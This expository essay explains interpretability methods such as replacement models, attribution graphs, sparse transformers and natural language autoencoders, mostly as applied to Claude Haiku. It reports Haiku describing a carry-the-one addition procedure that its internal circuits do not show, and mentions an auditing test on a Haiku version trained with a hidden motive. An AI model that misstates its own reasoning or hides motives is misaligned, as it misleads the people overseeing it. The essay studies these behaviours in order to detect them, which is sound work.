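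Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a replacement model chose the same next token as the original, an 18-layer research model. They used prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, and the best replacement matched it 50% of the time. The 50% figure isn't for Haiku, whose largest transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error (21.7% against 11.5%). The match rate also depends on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used prompts from its own experiments, so the two rates aren't comparable.

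### Restoring the output on one prompt

A model that picks a different word half the time is a poor guide to the original, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt, record the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output at each layer, and add these differences back as constants, called *error nodes*. They also copy the original's attention patterns and the factors by which layer normalisation rescales the residual stream. The resulting *local replacement model* has exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

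Error nodes guarantee this match, however bad the transcoder is. Suppose we replace the two-neuron network for distance with only the neuron that computes a − b. For the inputs 3 and 8, the replacement outputs 0 and the network outputs 5, so we add an error node of 5 to make the outputs agree. If we then change the 8 to a 9 and leave the error node alone, the replacement still outputs 5, but the network outputs 6. A local replacement model, like a LIME formula, is reliable only near the input it was built for.

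Error nodes influence later features, but nothing in the graph explains the error nodes themselves. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, disguised with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

Copying the attention patterns leaves a different gap, because the researchers can see what information moved from one word to another but not why. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The explanation connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, leaving out the interesting step, in which an attention head selects that word because it followed "Aunt". When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the explanation similarly omitted how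 the model picked out that option. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object task is largely about where heads attend, so this method could not have produced it.

### Pruning the graph

With attention fixed, each feature's total is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 contributes 3. An *attribution graph* shows all these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections.

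To decide which parts to keep, the researchers turn the contributions to each node into shares, ignoring their signs. If a feature receives 3 from one source and −1 from another, the shares are 75% and 25%. They then multiply the shares along every path to the output and add up the results. If that feature's own share of the output is 50%, the larger source has an influence of 75% × 50% = 37.5% along this path. By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, and then prune the connections in a similar way. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and about one in 500 connections.

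For a prompt that ends partway through an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared several settings:

| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

*Completeness* here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned ones. The researchers then simplified the graphs further by hand, grouping features that play similar roles. They did not measure how much the final diagrams leave out, partly because they chose to omit features that are necessary but obvious, such as those for "this is a math problem".

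Such losses can be large. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), other researchers found that about 100 sparse autoencoder features explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement. But the circuits they interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and estimated that it gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples from these successes and stressed that even these examples reveal only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples are therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not of how common those mechanisms are.

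### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains two main paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. This path gives only the rough size of the answer. On the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums that end in 5. The only number that is close to 92 and ends in 5 is 95. (There is also a path of intermediate precision, which the simplest version of the story leaves out.)

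The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this lookup step. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's total is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

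Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same paths as before and no sign of this procedure, so Haiku apparently had not added the numbers the way it described.

### Testing the explanation on Haiku itself

This account describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they reversed the activation of the features for a final 6, the path for the last digit weakened, the path for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the final 8, but adding the 6 to itself would not explain the 91 that Haiku gave when they suppressed the final 9, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. When they suppressed the features for rough size, the path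 for the last digit was largely unaffected. The two paths therefore work fairly independently in Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues found further evidence in a text that isn't about arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

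These tests let us discard the replacement model and keep what Norton calls an approximation. We can now describe Haiku as combining a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit, with evidence from tests on Haiku itself.

Some interventions are weaker tests than others. Suppose feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C. The researchers hold attention fixed during their interventions and calculate the connection from A to B from the original model's weights, so suppressing A is almost certain to affect B as predicted. The effects on C and on the final answer could differ from the prediction, so they are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

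The interventions were also stronger than simply removing a feature: the researchers often had to push features to negative values to change the answer, and they usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. In a more systematic check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same small change in the original model and in its local replacement, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers, so we should trust a long chain of steps less than a short one.

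The cross-layer design can also hide steps. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer, which write directly to the later layers. This is easier to read, and training favours it because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than seven. But if the original model passes the information from layer to layer, the shortcut exists only in the replacement model.

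### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues studied another kind of stand-in, transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero. They trained these weight-sparse transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest ones only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* networks that predicted text equally well.

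One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It needs no error nodes, because it describes the sparse network itself.

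Another circuit in the sparse network decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This suggests that they use a similar method, although different methods could share a weakness.

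To connect the two kinds of network more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse network's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single, then used the bridges to carry this change into the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, choosing between a colon and a new line. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the dense network had only four layers.

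Sparse networks may also be readable because of a property that dense networks lack. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse networks have a meaning of their own, but that this is not true of dense networks. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability. For the most capable models, Gao and colleagues therefore suggest building a bridged stand-in for one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

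### Describing an activation in words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that explains an activation in words instead of with a graph. One copy of Claude turns the activation into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. The text keeps whatever helps to identify the activation, such as a rhyme that Claude is planning to use. It leaves out the steps that produced the activation and how later layers use it.

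A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true. One text mentioned a white jacket that did not appear in the original passage. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods. The texts can still be useful. In a test with a version of Haiku that had a hidden motive, auditors who used them identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. (None of the auditors had access to the data that had instilled the motive.)

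### One decomposition or several

One network can have several replacement models that divide it into different parts. Michael Weisberg calls a similar practice in science *multiple-models idealization*. Scientists build several models of the same thing with incompatible assumptions and use them together because no single model serves every purpose. Weather forecasters, for instance, consult several models of the atmosphere. Unlike McMullin's Galilean idealization, this practice doesn't depend on the hope that one corrected model will eventually replace the others.

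*Feature splitting* is a good test of whether this attitude suits neural networks. As researchers give a transcoder more features, general features tend to split into more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. As the transcoder grew, the features were active on fewer of the prompts. A smaller transcoder's features would be more general, but it would capture less of what Haiku does.

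Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting looks like a failure only if we assume there is one true decomposition, and they reject that assumption. The Anthropic researchers already adapt their features to the question when they group them by hand. In one prompt, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers treated them as one because only the initial "D" mattered for the acronym.

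A realist such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept the grouping and still hold that there is a fact about what the network computes. General and specific features can both be real, just as dogs and animals are, and Ameisen and colleagues think future methods should represent several levels at once. Some splitting also looks like a defect in the tool rather than another legitimate perspective on the network. For example, researchers have found features such as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", which arise when more specific features take over some of a general feature's cases.

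The realist can also point to successful interventions. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This would be a strange coincidence if the step through Texas were only a convenient description of the network. A pluralist can reply that the result shows something in Haiku carries the information about the state, but not that there is only one correct way to divide it into features.

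Feature splitting does not settle the dispute, because a general feature for "during" and several specific ones can all be correct. The two graphs for Copenhagen are harder to reconcile, because information passes through a chain of features in one and goes directly from the first layer to the later ones in the other. Researchers may have good reasons to use both graphs, but if suppressing the middle of the chain in the original network disrupts the later steps, the graph with the direct path misrepresents how that network works.
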